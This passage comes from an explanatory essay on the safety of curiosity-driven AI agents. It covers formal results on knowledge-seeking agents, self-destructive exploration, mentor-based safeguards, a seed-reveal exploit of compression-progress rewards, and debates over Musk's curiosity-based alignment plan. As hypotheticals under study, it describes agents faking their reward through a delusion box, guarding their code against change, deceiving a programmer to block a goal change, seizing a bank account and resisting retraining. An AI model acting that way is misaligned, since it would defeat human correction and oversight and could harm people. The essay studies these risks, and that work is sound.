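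Both agents provably learn. Orseau proved that the 2011 agent approaches optimal performance at gathering knowledge if it weighs the near and distant future in certain ways. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that this holds for both agents in every deterministic computable environment. The 2013 agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. AIXI achieves much less. Aslanides notes that it is only sure to learn how good its own policy is, and may never find out that another would have been better.

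The 2013 agent also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. A knowledge-seeking agent places no value on jumping into a trap where nothing ever changes, because it would learn nothing there. An agent that wanted to predict its future would have a reason to jump in, because it could then predict everything perfectly. Orseau discusses this in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*.

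### The delusion box

A capable agent may find it easier to falsify its observations than to achieve anything. Ring and Orseau study this with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can give the box any program it likes, and the box then changes what the agent observes. At first it passes everything through unaltered. Ring and Orseau ask what four ideal agents would do with it:

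- The reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward that arrives as part of its observations. It programs the box to show the highest reward at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent gets its utility when its observations show that it has reached a goal. It has the box produce those observations whenever this is quicker than reaching the goal.
- The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 point for each observation it predicts correctly. It has the box produce a simple repeating sequence.
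- The knowledge-seeking agent is the one from 2011. It does not keep using the box.

If the reinforcement-learning agent expects an average reward of 0.5 per step without the box, it will use the box by the time it is about two-thirds confident that the box exists. It can still see the rest of the world because it needs to overwrite only its reward, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations and can no longer see the world.

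The knowledge-seeking agent can learn that the box exists and how it works. After that, it gains nothing from the box, because it wrote the program and already knows what the box will show. Only the world behind the box can rule out more possible environments. In the interview, Orseau says more generally that an agent can fake rewards by manipulating its surroundings but cannot fake knowledge.

This is a point in favour of curiosity, because designers worry that a capable agent will seize control of its reward signal and neglect its task, and a knowledge-seeking agent has no such shortcut. But the argument has gaps. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" because not all of them are rigorous proofs, and their result about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its environment. They expect, but do not prove, that the learning version would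 behave in the same way. Orseau also concedes that the 2011 agent's tendency to stare at a detuned television could count as self-delusion.

The argument also relies on unlimited computing power. An ideal agent knows what its own program will output, but a real one could use the box to get digits of pi that it hasn't calculated yet. If its reward were learning progress or compression progress, it might set itself puzzles for a long time without observing the world.

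Ring and Orseau then make the agents mortal by letting the environment read and rewrite their code. The reinforcement-learning agent can get the maximum reward forever as long as its code stays intact, so under reasonable conditions it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent doesn't become a pure survival agent, because staying intact doesn't teach it anything. But it still has to prevent changes to its code so that it can keep choosing its actions intelligently. Ring and Orseau describe it as somewhat more timid once it can die.

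They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence because it does what its designers intended, which is to learn about its environment. People are part of that environment, both as things to learn about and as possible causes of changes to the agent's code. The utility function has no term for their welfare, so an agent that refuses to deceive itself about people could still harm them.

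### Trying everything

The best-known theorem about the dangers of exploration concerns agents that maximise an ordinary reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, ask what happens to an agent that explores enough to be sure of eventually acting as well as possible. They call an agent with policy π strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

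V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1

as time goes on. V^π(h) is the discounted reward that the agent can expect after history h if it follows its policy, and V*(h) is what the best possible policy would earn from the same position. For the weak version of this property, the gap only has to shrink to zero on average over time.

This standard is lenient because it compares the agent only with other policies "from the same position". An agent that has fallen into a pit and can never earn reward again counts as optimal, because no other policy would do better from there.

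Theorists have designed several agents that meet the weak or the strong standard. Two of them, BayesExp and Inq, do it by borrowing from Orseau's work. They maximise reward most of the time, but when they expect to learn enough, they explore for a while like a knowledge-seeking agent. Their exploration becomes rarer over time because they start with finite uncertainty and so have only a finite amount to learn.

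The theorem is that if such an agent is in a world that satisfies one assumption, then any event you care to name will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent no longer gets recurring, recognisable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues apply this to the event "the agent gets destroyed". The proof has five steps:

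1. Suppose that the agent keeps getting the chance to carry out some plan, such as jumping off a cliff, but does so only a limited number of times, say three.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the fourth jump, after which it gives the agent the highest possible reward for ever.
3. A computer could simulate this second world, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to do well there too. But the agent's experience is the same in both worlds, so it behaves the same in both and never makes the fourth jump.
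4. In the second world, it therefore keeps passing up a perfect future, and the gap between its value and the best possible value never closes. This contradicts asymptotic optimality. So the agent has to try every plan again and again, without end, for as long as it gets the chance.
5. If one of those plans has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, its luck will eventually run out. With a 1 per cent chance of destruction each time, it has about 4 chances in 100,000 of surviving a thousand attempts.

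As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent has to settle that question. The researcher thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he could never find out.

Step 4 uses the one assumption about the real world, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven. It rules out a future in which the agent gets near-maximal reward for ever, because such an agent would have nothing better to look for. The assumption is mild, and the three existing agents they discuss end up destroyed or incapacitated even without it. The requirement that the agent succeed in every computable environment is much stronger, because those environments include worlds as contrived as the one in step 2. The result also concerns an infinite future and gives no estimate of when the disaster will come.

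Dropping this requirement removes the danger that the theorem describes. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, because it may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two buttons. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a 50% chance to it never giving 1. At the start, pressing the uncertain button once and giving up if it gives 0 has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. If the button still gives 0 at step 100, the chance that it will ever give 1 falls to about 1 in 103, and the agent should never press it again, even though it might miss a larger reward.

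Orseau's proof that knowledge-seeking agents avoid inescapable traps doesn't carry over to BayesExp or Inq, even though they borrow that agent's way of exploring. This is probably because they explore in bursts and count only what they can learn during each burst, ignoring the learning they would lose afterwards. The paper's theorem therefore doesn't show that a pure knowledge-seeker would destroy itself. "Curiosity" in the paper's title means exploring enough to satisfy a very demanding guarantee, whatever the agent's goal.

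### From the agent to the people around it

The proven danger is to the agent. Cohen and colleagues describe it as accidental, because the agent explores without knowing what is safe. Since the theorem covers any event, one could also apply it to "the agent kills a bystander" and conclude that this will either happen or become inaccessible.

But the second of these outcomes is bad only for the agent. Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated because, they argue, an advanced agent in the real world that couldn't destroy itself would have lost much of its ability to act. A bystander is safe from an agent that can no longer kill them, and the agent could lose that ability by destroying itself first.

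The argument extends to bystanders only if we also assume that the agent keeps getting opportunities to harm them, with at least some fixed chance of doing so each time, until the harm occurs. This is plausible for an agent that runs a chemical plant from a computer in another city, because one bad experiment could kill people near the plant without damaging the computer. It is much less plausible for a small robot in a sealed laboratory, which would probably break itself long before it hurt anyone.

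A curious agent could also endanger people by seeking influence, not just by accident. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) examines a variant of AIXI and reinterprets one term in its formula as a bonus for empowerment. An agent with this bonus prefers a place where it has many options and partial knowledge to one where it has few options and less information. The paper describes this as a tendency to seek power that may conflict with human interests if nothing moderates it. That conflict arises only if the agent gains its influence at people's expense. The agent eventually arrives at the same policy as ordinary AIXI, so the result doesn't show that the bonus makes it more dangerous than AIXI in the long run.

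### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues offer a remedy in the same paper, an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own but sometimes lets a mentor choose its actions. The mentor can be a person or a program that people already trust, and it doesn't have to be especially good at the task. Mentee's curiosity determines when it explores, since it is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor.

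Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor would, and that the probability of it handing over control falls to zero. They also tested an approximate version on a 10-by-10 grid. Some squares gave a reward of 1 with 75 per cent probability, and each square had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap that gave −30 at every step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than BayesExp, Inq and a third asymptotically optimal agent. Those three agents all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed over control on about 7 per cent of its steps.

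Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but when Mentee is maximising reward instead of exploring, it may generalise badly and do something disastrous that its mentor would never have done.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this with an agent that plans for the worst case. It keeps its most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold β, such as 95 per cent. It then picks the policy whose worst result across those models is best. It lets the mentor act if the mentor might do much better, or if every available action has a worst case of zero reward.

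Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E within a broad class, the probability that the agent never causes E before its mentor does is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E·w(μ))

where w(μ) is the starting weight of the true world and c_E is a constant that depends on the event. The idea is that the agent's models include one that is exactly like the real world, except that all reward stops for ever once E has happened. The agent's past experience can't rule this model out, because E has never happened. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent plans for, so causing E always has a worst case of zero.

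This protects bystanders as well as the agent, because E could be the death of a person. Nobody has to define the catastrophe for the agent or even be able to recognise it, as long as the mentor would never cause it. But the agent can need to be extremely pessimistic. If c_E·w(μ) were one in a million, β would have to be 0.99999999 for a 99 per cent guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting the agent with a long period under the mentor's control, which would raise the effective value of w(μ). They offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

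*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) achieves similar protection with a simpler design. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is a large number. After a long run of ordinary rewards, it believes that trying anything new could gain it little but lose it a great deal. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. If L is 999, a 0.2 per cent chance of getting −L for ever is enough to trigger the handover.

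The agent also hands over control at random to learn from its mentors, but it does this less and less often. The chance that it starts a period of mentor control is one in ten at step 1,000 and one in a hundred at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent becomes competitive with its best mentor at almost all steps. They also give a rate at which this happens, which Cohen and Hutter could not do. They prove too that, if L is large enough, the agent acting on its own never causes a given event before a mentor does. Each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the required L.

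This agent is still uncomputable. It also treats good surprises like bad ones, so it would avoid a harmless result that its mentors could never have achieved. It might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reject asymptotic optimality as a standard because an agent can meet it despite past disasters. In their example, one of two untried actions leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. The agent can't tell from experience which is which, so no method of learning alone can guarantee a good result. Their agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and assumes that what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. They compare its total reward with what the mentor would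 have earned from the same starting point, so an irreversible mistake counts against it permanently. They prove that, under standard assumptions, its average shortfall per step and its rate of asking for help both approach zero over time.

An agent without a mentor can sometimes protect itself by doing nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a simpler problem in which the agent can always decline to act and receive zero reward, while acting may bring a small gain or an unlimited loss. A cautious agent can learn to do well if its situations are independent samples from the same source. But if every situation is far from anything it knows, it has no safe way to find out when acting would bring a gain.

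These safeguards suit an agent that explores in order to do a job, since it can earn its reward in familiar situations once it has learned enough. A curiosity maximiser would lose much more reward under them, because it earns reward by entering unfamiliar situations, where a cautious agent stops or asks for help.

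## The argument that a built-in drive to learn is dangerous

The theorems about ideal agents do not show whether a curious machine with limited computing power would harm people. The argument that it would is mostly informal, and part of it began as a question after a conference talk.

In 2009 Schmidhuber presented his theory of compression progress at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI. The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine that reported live from the talk, describes his examples of a robot in a dark room, music, and caricature, in which an artist captures a famous face in a few lines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that hosted the conference, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responded with his own example during questions. In a 2016 talk, which appears in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, he recalled objecting that an agent that wanted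 as much compression progress as possible would do best to build something that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key.

### A million bits from a short secret

A simple way to work through the example uses a pseudorandom generator, a short program that turns a small secret number, called the seed, into a long string of bits. If the generator is good, nobody without the seed can tell the string from coin flips in any practical amount of time. Suppose the agent builds a device with a seed of 128 bits and an output of 1,000,000 bits:

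1. The device picks a seed out of the agent's sight and shows it the output. The agent finds no regularity, so it has to store all 1,000,000 bits, and it earns nothing.
2. The device shows the agent the seed. The agent's record is now 1,000,128 bits long.
3. The agent replaces the output with an instruction to run the generator on that seed. If the generator takes 2,000 bits to write down, the whole record shrinks to 2,128 bits, and the agent earns 998,000 bits of compression progress.

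The agent earns slightly more from the next device, because it has already stored the generator. By comparison, a novel of 500,000 characters takes up 4 million bits at 8 bits per character. Even if the agent could compress the novel to nothing, it would earn no more than from about four devices, each of which might take only a second.

Yudkowsky's device encrypts a regular stream, such as a long run of 0s, but the effect is the same as running a pseudorandom generator. A common kind of cipher combines the message with the output of such a generator, and if the message is all 0s, the result is that output.

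The trick works much less well with some other curiosity rewards. An agent that maximised information gain would earn only about 128 bits per device, because the seed is all it doesn't know about the device. Learning progress, in its simplest form, scores only the newest observation, so the agent would get nothing for explaining the million bits it saw earlier. An agent that maximised surprise would earn its million bits by watching the output and wouldn't need the seed.

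Looks (2010) described much the same idea at about the same time in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, crediting Steve Rayhawk with an example in which a seed of n bits produces an output of 2n bits. Revealing the seed saves about n bits, so the agent can make the reward as large as it likes by using longer seeds. Looks concludes only that some things count as interesting under Schmidhuber's definition although they would bore most people.

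Yudkowsky drew a stronger conclusion because he thought Schmidhuber was proposing a goal for AI. *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work about AI alignment, says Schmidhuber recommended compression progress as the best and most moral goal an AI could have. The live report in The New Atlantis describes a theory of curiosity, art and humour, and mentions no such claim. Schmidhuber also sounds much less hopeful in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, where he says that all attempts to ensure that there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". He expects users to give such systems many different goals, some of which will conflict with human ones. The objection applies to any agent that maximises his formula, whatever he meant in 2009.

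### When the trick fails

An agent can't earn the reward with a seed it chose itself. Schmidhuber's agent stores everything it senses and does, so the seed would already be in its record when the output arrived. It could describe the million bits briefly from the start, and revealing the seed later would not shorten the description. The seed therefore has to stay hidden from the agent until the reveal. In Arbital's version, the devices generate their own secrets, which is easy to arrange with 128 coin flips inside a closed box.

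The trick would also fail if the agent had unlimited computing power. It could try every possible seed until one reproduced the beginning of the output, and it would then have nothing to gain from the reveal. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible seeds, so a machine that tested a billion billion per second would need roughly ten trillion years to try them all.

Looks considers scoring that ignores running time. Learning the seed then brings no reward, because a program that searches through all the seeds is very short and already counts as a short description of the output, however long it would take to run. If each doubling of the running time counts as one extra bit, Looks estimates that the gain from learning the seed is roughly the logarithm of its length, or 7 bits for a 128-bit seed. That estimate leaves out the 128 or so bits of output that the search must store to recognise the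 right seed. Including them raises the gain to about 135 bits, which is still tiny compared with a million.

But Looks points out that compression progress is meant for machines that can't carry out such a search. A real agent can use only the regularities it finds, so the trick works for it.

Rewarding expected progress, which is how Schmidhuber and Herrmann now define interestingness, doesn't prevent it either. An agent that built the device expects the seed to arrive and save it nearly a million bits, so the scrambled output would be among the most interesting things it could look at. Engineers could instead subtract expected progress from actual progress, so that the agent earned nothing for a reveal it had foreseen. But an agent with accurate expectations would then expect an average reward of zero from every activity and would have no reason to explore.

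Looks suggests weighting the data by how much they matter, so that the agent would earn reward for compressing a book or images of human faces but none for compressing a pseudorandom string. The designers then have to decide which data matter, and the agent may find a way round their list. It could build a device that draws a million invented faces from a hidden seed and then reveals the seed. Yudkowsky warns of this pattern in his 2016 talk, using the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile. Its programmers forbid it to give people heroin, so it looks for a way to make their brains produce more of their own opiates.

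### What the scrambled data show about danger

Arbital treats the example as a case of a more general mistake. A designer thinks of several things an AI might do to achieve a goal U, such as making art, doing science or staring at a wall. Of these, science scores highest on U and is also good by the designer's own standard, V, so the designer concludes that an AI with goal U will do science. But the AI can choose from a larger set of options, and one that the designer never thought of scores higher on U and much lower on V. Most people would miss it too, because people tend to look for plans they would find worthwhile themselves.

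Testing might not reveal the problem. While an agent cannot build devices, reading and experimenting may be its best source of compression progress, so it would look like an eager scientist. Its behaviour would change only once it had a better source.

Yudkowsky returned to the example with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add that an AI with more devices gets more reward. It could find simple explanations thousands or millions of times more often than by talking to people, and it would not be bothered that the activity was hollow.

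They also offer some evidence that selecting hard for a result can produce it in unpleasant ways. Biologists once wondered whether animal populations would evolve restraint to avoid outgrowing their food supply. In the late 1970s Michael Wade and colleagues bred beetles under artificial conditions that favoured groups with slow population growth. Rather than learning to eat less, some beetles laid eggs less successfully, some took longer to mature, and some became cannibals that preferred larvae. The experiment supports the general point that selection may find a solution nobody would have chosen, but it is not evidence about curiosity in particular.

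Watching scrambled data is harmless in itself. An agent content with one device in a locked room would pose about as little danger as an agent stuck in front of a noisy TV. The example is a reason for fear only if the agent wants many more devices and takes what it needs to build them.

### Curiosity at other people's expense

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how future AI systems might learn the way human brains do, thinks ordinary curiosity causes trouble without any such trick. He expects programmers to include a curiosity drive in their AI's reward because it will help the AI learn better. But he thinks the drive makes it harder to align the AI, meaning to give it the motives its designers intended. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2026) counts curiosity among the rewards for things that designers don't ultimately want.

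In one of his examples, an AI finds him in a burning house. It has a reason to save him because it cares about his welfare, but it is also very curious about how people behave when they are on fire, which gives it a reason to wait and watch.

One reply is that a curious AI would be a better rescuer, because it would consider more ways into the house and might notice a fire hose that another AI would miss. Byrnes agrees that he would want his rescuer to be as capable as possible, but capability only helps if the AI tries to rescue him, and he worries that it might not.

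This argument needs very few assumptions. Anything an agent values besides what people want can conflict with what people want, even if it is only a small bonus for tidiness. So the example shows that curiosity can compete with concern for people, but not how often the agent would put curiosity first. Curiosity also makes an agent's goals harder to predict. An agent that likes tidiness will want much the same things next year, whereas a curious agent loses interest in whatever it has already understood, and its designers can't easily foresee what it will want to study next.

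Curiosity also differs from most rewards because it depends partly on what the agent thinks. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes distinguishes such rewards from rewards for what an agent visibly does, such as winning at chess. He believes that rewards for visible behaviour will eventually produce AI that misbehaves in secret, because a penalty for lying is hard to tell apart from a penalty for getting caught. He therefore hopes to find safe rewards that depend on the agent's thoughts, with human sympathy as a model, but he thinks curiosity makes the safety problem worse.

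Curiosity depends on thoughts, so an agent may be able to satisfy it without doing anything in the world. Byrnes mentions Rule 110, a simple rule for colouring a row of cells black or white, in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule can produce endlessly complicated patterns, and a curious agent might study them in its head forever. Byrnes concludes that the agent would need a second drive to direct its curiosity towards people and their language. An agent that only studied Rule 110 would be useless, but it would have little reason to hurt anyone unless it wanted more computing power.

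### Unsafe alone, but hard to avoid

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, debated these questions at length with Byrnes. They agree that an AI driven only to learn would be unsafe. Cannell adds that a very capable AI almost requires a drive to learn, because extrinsic rewards in the real world are too sparse to learn from.

Cannell treats curiosity and empowerment as two versions of the same basic motive, and thinks the human brain relies heavily on some form of empowerment. He argues that an agent seeking influence over the world would not become absorbed in working through Rule 110 patterns in its head, because doing so gives it no influence. Byrnes considers empowerment unnecessary, since a curious agent that plans ahead can work out for itself that influence would help it learn. The difference matters less for safety than it might seem, because the agent ends up seeking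 influence on both views, though on Byrnes's it starts later.

They also discuss a developer, Alice, who wants an AI to make her rich. She rewards it for satisfying its curiosity and for any increase in her bank balance. Cannell points out that an AI more capable than Alice could get the most reward by taking control of the account, and would then no longer need her. Byrnes agrees that the plan would be disastrous, but thinks there is a good chance someone would try it anyway. In this example, the AI wants to take the account because of the reward for the bank balance, while curiosity mostly makes it better at finding a way in.

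Cannell's remedy is to add something like human empathy, so that the AI treats people's goals partly as its own. He concedes that this empathy would probably be more fragile than the drive to learn, and might be hard to keep working as the AI became more capable. Byrnes fears that developers won't know how to build it, or will leave it out of an experiment to see what happens.

Cannell and Byrnes both reason mainly from their beliefs about the brain and from small examples, and they disagree about how much of human motivation a general drive to learn can explain. For instance, Cannell thinks it explains the wish for status, while Byrnes thinks people have separate social instincts for that. If Byrnes is right, people are a poor guide to what an AI with only a learning drive would be like, because every curious person also has those instincts.

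### Energy, instruments and staying switched on

Learning takes resources. A curious agent may need a telescope to see further, electricity to run it and computers to analyse the images. The agent also can't learn anything after someone switches it off. If its curiosity has no limit, it always has a reason to get more resources.

This is instrumental convergence applied to curiosity. Byrnes shows how instrumental convergence can lead to deception, using the example of an AI whose goal is to cure cancer. When its programmer opens a laptop to change that goal, the AI prefers to trick the programmer rather than allow the change, because the change would make a cure less likely.

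The reasoning works equally well if the goal is to learn as much as possible or to make as many paperclips as possible. So the need for resources does not make curiosity more dangerous than other unlimited goals.

A built-in drive to learn can still be more dangerous than the goal an agent would have had without it. If a robot built to deliver today's parcels also has an unlimited reward for learning, it has a reason to keep acquiring things after the last delivery.

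Curiosity may also make an agent capable sooner. An AI that wants paperclips has to divide its time between making them and improving its factory. An AI that wants knowledge faces less of a conflict, because much of what it learns for its own sake will also help it learn more. People also restrict access to some of the most informative things, such as private letters, unpublished research and samples of dangerous viruses. A curious AI might want these for their own sake, while an AI that wanted paperclips would care about them only if they helped it make paperclips.

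Some curious agents, however, would need few resources. One that maximised surprise might need only a source of noise and a reliable power supply. One that maximised information gain and started with limited uncertainty could gain only a limited amount of information, so additional resources would bring it less and less.

The danger depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. Byrnes traces the whole problem to preferences about the distant future, meaning weeks, months or longer, because an investment needs that much time to produce a net gain. Suppose an agent earns 1 bit per step and could stop for 1,000 steps to build an instrument that would earn it 3 bits per step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.999, continuing as before is worth 1,000 bits and building the instrument is worth about 1,100, so the agent builds it. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards 1,000 steps away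 are worth practically nothing, so the agent never builds it.

Engineers could therefore make a curious agent much safer by making it short-sighted. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes objects that an AI with no preferences about the future would achieve little, and that a less careful company would soon overtake its developer. But he thinks a powerful AI might care about other things as well as future results, as people do.

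Byrnes's sketch of such an AI in *Reward Function Design* gives each plan two scores, one for how many paperclips it would produce and one for how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control. The word "remain" matters because an AI that cared only that humans ended up in control could take power now and give it back later. One could build a curious AI the same way, with knowledge in place of paperclips. Byrnes calls his proposal stripped-down, and it leaves open how to make an AI understand "in control" in the intended way.

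Schmidhuber also expects resources to matter, but for a different reason. In the interview about AI risk, he predicts that physics and the supply of resources will eventually determine which goals help AIs multiply and dominate, and that the survivors will then decide which values count as good. If he is right, a curious AI that left resources to others would tend to lose out to AIs that took them, so competition could make resource-seeking common even if many designers avoided it.

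### Turning the drive down

Under some conditions, a small weight β can ensure that the agent puts curiosity aside whenever it conflicts with something important. Suppose the engineers limit the curiosity reward to 1 per step, set β at 0.01 and use a discount factor of 0.99. All the curiosity reward the agent could ever collect is then worth at most 1 point, so a penalty of 10 points for injuring someone outweighs it. But with a discount factor of 0.9999, the maximum rises to 100 points, and the same penalty may no longer be enough.

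Without a limit per step, a small weight offers much less protection. At a β of 0.001, a million bits from one scrambled-data device would still earn the agent 1,000 points, as much as delivering 100 parcels at 10 points each. Scaling the curiosity reward by its recent size, as Burda and colleagues do, would reduce these numbers, but the devices would still earn the agent more than any other kind of learning.

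Keeping β small also does not prevent harms that the task reward leaves out. A robot that earns points only for delivering letters loses nothing by reading them first, provided they still arrive on time, so even slight curiosity gives it a reason to read them. After the day's deliveries, when nothing it does can affect its task reward, curiosity is its only remaining motive, so it behaves the same way whether β is 0.001 or 1.

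Another possibility is to limit how much learning the agent values over its lifetime. After, say, 10,000 bits, more learning would be worth nothing to it. Being satisfied by each answer wouldn't be enough, because the agent could go straight on to another question.

A limited goal can still lead to unlimited effort, as with Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. A curious agent with a lifetime limit would have less to doubt, since it could look up its total in its own memory. But a strict maximiser might still try to protect that memory from errors and from its programmers. Arbital also mentions mild optimisation, in which the AI settles for a good result without looking for the best one. Such an AI might never build devices. The entry adds that mild optimisation is not sufficient by itself, because a result that is good enough for the AI may still be bad for people.

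Engineers can also reduce β to zero during training. Exploring takes time, so later training should discourage it where it no longer helps with the task. But if exploring doesn't hurt the agent's performance, training would not discourage it. For example, a robot that learned to read letters while β was high might keep reading them after β reached zero.

The agent can also start trying to keep such a habit. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would reward them, but they act on the values they already have. Some people with an addiction take medicine that stops the drug from being pleasant, which in effect changes their reward to fit their values. An AI that had come to value exploring might likewise resist training that would make it stop. This is less likely if the engineers lower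 β early, while the agent is still too simple to understand what training does to it.

Many AI systems stop learning when training ends, so engineers have a clear deadline for switching the drive off. The brain-like AI that Byrnes expects would keep learning as long as it ran, so someone would have to decide when it no longer needed curiosity.

### Leaving the drive out

Soares argues that a capable mind can do without a built-in drive to learn. To learn about the world, an AI has to do many of the things that curiosity makes people do, such as noticing when it is surprised and looking for an explanation, but that doesn't mean it has to feel curious or value exploring for its own sake. He compares this with survival. An AI that wants to fetch coffee doesn't need to fear death to avoid walking in front of a truck, because it can work out that being hit would stop it from delivering the coffee.

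Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, reaches a similar conclusion by asking why animals are curious and playful. A kitten has to practise pouncing because nobody can copy the skill from an adult cat's brain into its own. Robotic cats could all start with the same fully trained network, and each would need only a few seconds to adjust to its own body. In Branwen's view, AI systems will learn to explore if and only if exploring increases their reward, so they don't need a special drive to do it.

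He also describes a way for a large group to explore without any curious members. Suppose 1,000 robots share their experience, and the evidence so far makes it 70 per cent likely that the northern road is faster than the southern one. The system sends 700 robots north and 300 south, and each robot acts as if it were certain that its own road is faster. All of them then learn from the combined results. The group has tested both roads, although no robot valued finding out which was faster. The robots may also need to explore less if they can learn from records of what people have already tried. Branwen cites GPT-4, a language model that learned mainly by predicting text, as a system that did well without any built-in drives of this kind.

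The main counterargument is that practising for a curiosity reward may be how an AI learns to plan well in the first place. A skilled planner can see that it needs information and go and find it, but a beginner can't yet plan that well.

Byrnes thinks a curiosity drive is probably essential early in training, but that engineers might be able to turn it off once the AI understands its own abilities well enough. He has read extremely boring books because he needed the information in them, even though he was more curious about almost anything else. An AI could likewise look for information because it needs it. He compares believing that an AI would always need the drive to believing that a chess program needs a built-in love of its queen. The chess program AlphaZero played against itself and learned from experience when its queen was worth protecting.

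Cannell's position is close to this in practice. He would use the drive to get learning started, but never as the AI's only or final goal. So the disagreement is mostly about how long an AI needs the drive and whether it would disappear when its designers wanted it to. Branwen's examples suggest that some systems may never need it, especially if they can learn from people or from each other, but they don't show what a single agent would need in a place where nobody had been before.

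Some researchers want AI that keeps inventing new things without a fixed target, and for them leaving out the drive to learn would defeat the purpose. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between creativity and control in such systems, because designers value them for producing things that nobody planned. The problem can also arise when an open-ended search designs new learning algorithms or whole AI systems. In that case, removing curiosity from the finished AI wouldn't make the search that produced it more predictable.

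An AI that explored only to achieve its goals would have no use for scrambled data and no reason to watch a man burn. But it would still try to get electricity, computers and time if they helped with its goals, and look behind a locked door if it expected to find something useful there.

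## The argument that an AI curious about humans would protect them

Musk wants to give a very capable AI the kind of drive that Yudkowsky and Byrnes warn about. He agrees that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and he doesn't expect people to stay in control of it. But he thinks an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would have a reason to keep humans around, because humans are interesting.

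### How the proposal changed between 2023 and 2026

Musk explained the idea in July 2023, when he presented xAI. As Shin reported, he said that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He guessed that humanity was more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.

Musk offered curiosity as an alternative to programming an AI with moral rules. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes his reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a critique of the idea. One was that somebody would have to decide whose morality to program. The other was the "Waluigi effect", named after the Nintendo character who is Luigi's opposite. According to this theory, teaching an AI to be good also teaches it what the opposite would be, and a small disturbance could then flip it from good to bad. Alexander sees little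 evidence for the effect. He adds that if it were real, a curious AI might also flip into one that preferred dull moon rocks to people.

By his February 2026 interview with Patel, Musk had made curiosity part of a larger aim, to understand the universe. He reasoned that an AI can't understand the universe unless it exists and is curious, so it would want intelligence to spread, last longer and take more forms. He thought it would also want to know where humanity was heading, so it would want humanity to continue. He planned to give Grok, xAI's language model, a separate reminder to expand human consciousness.

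Musk spoke to his biographer Walter Isaacson in October. Isaacson told Allen (2026), in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*, that he had started his podcast to press the builders of AI on its dangers. In Huxiu's edited translation of the conversation, Musk names truth-seeking and curiosity as the most important principles for making AI safe. He also argues that a human society spread over several planets would offer a curious AI far more information than a barren universe would.

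In December, Musk put more weight on other values when he spoke on a podcast. Purificacion (2026), in *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image*, identifies it as *God Coded*. In Huxiu's edited translation, Musk hopes to instil in AI the values of freedom of action, thought and speech, and of advancement by merit. He credits the goal of maximising humanity's freedom of action to someone he heard at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico years earlier, and limits that freedom to actions that don't harm others.

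This change matters because one attraction of curiosity in 2023 was that nobody would have to choose moral values for the AI. Freedom is a moral value, so somebody would have to choose it.

Schmidhuber has made a related claim in talks and interviews over many years. He expects curious AIs to be fascinated by life and by their origins in human civilisation, and therefore to protect both, at least until they fully understand them.

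### The argument in steps

Neither Musk nor Schmidhuber has set out the argument formally. A strong version of it would go like this:

1. Training gives the AI a lasting drive to learn as much as it can about the universe.
2. Humans have a lot to teach it, and will continue to.
3. The resources that humans use would teach it less if it used them for anything else.
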